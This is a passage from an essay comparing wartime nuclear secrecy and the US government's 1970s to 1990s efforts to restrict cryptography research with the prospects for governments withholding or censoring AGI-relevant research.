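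Withholding information also revealed that it mattered. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Spies later brought the Soviet Union much of what the journals had withheld. *Can knowledge hurt you* describes a smaller postwar example from the Smyth report, an official American history of the bomb. A few sentences about fission products that hinder a reaction disappeared between two public editions, so anyone who compared the editions could see which sentences officials thought important.

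### The cryptographers' refusal

Cryptography looked easier to control, because governments had dominated it for decades. In 1970 James Ellis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, but GCHQ kept both discoveries secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT rediscovered essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA.

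GCHQ's idea stayed secret for six years and its method for four, longer than any of the delays in AI. But few outsiders were working on the problem at first, while thousands of people now look for better AI algorithms. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, two decades after the method became public.

In July 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that researchers might violate arms export rules if they presented cryptography research at international conferences. The cryptographer Martin Hellman presented his work anyway that October. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, then withdrew them after protests. That year the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using the export rules to restrict cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.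 From 1981 researchers could send papers to the NSA for voluntary review, but they were free to ignore its advice.

The government had more success restricting products. For much of the 1990s, American companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, even though anyone could read about stronger methods. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet after its release in 1991, and MIT Press later printed its code as a book because export rules were more lenient for printed code. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions, under pressure from companies that were losing business and from court cases such as Bernstein's.

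The physicists were few, largely knew one another, and mostly agreed that a Nazi bomb would be a disaster. By 1940 they were also keeping secret a measurement that others could repeat only with scarce, pure material. Cryptographers disagreed with the government about whether publication was harmful at all, because they thought open criticism made codes safer. Banks and software companies wanted the results, anyone with a computer could test a published method, and foreign programmers could write their own versions.

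Like the physicists, frontier AI companies are few, and their most valuable results may be measurements from training runs that hardly anyone else can afford. They already keep many of these results secret, so a government would not have to censor those results. University and independent researchers are more like the cryptographers. If the missing piece of AGI is an algorithm that one of them can test on a cheap computer and post online, an American official would have few more ways to stop its publication than the NSA had in 1977.
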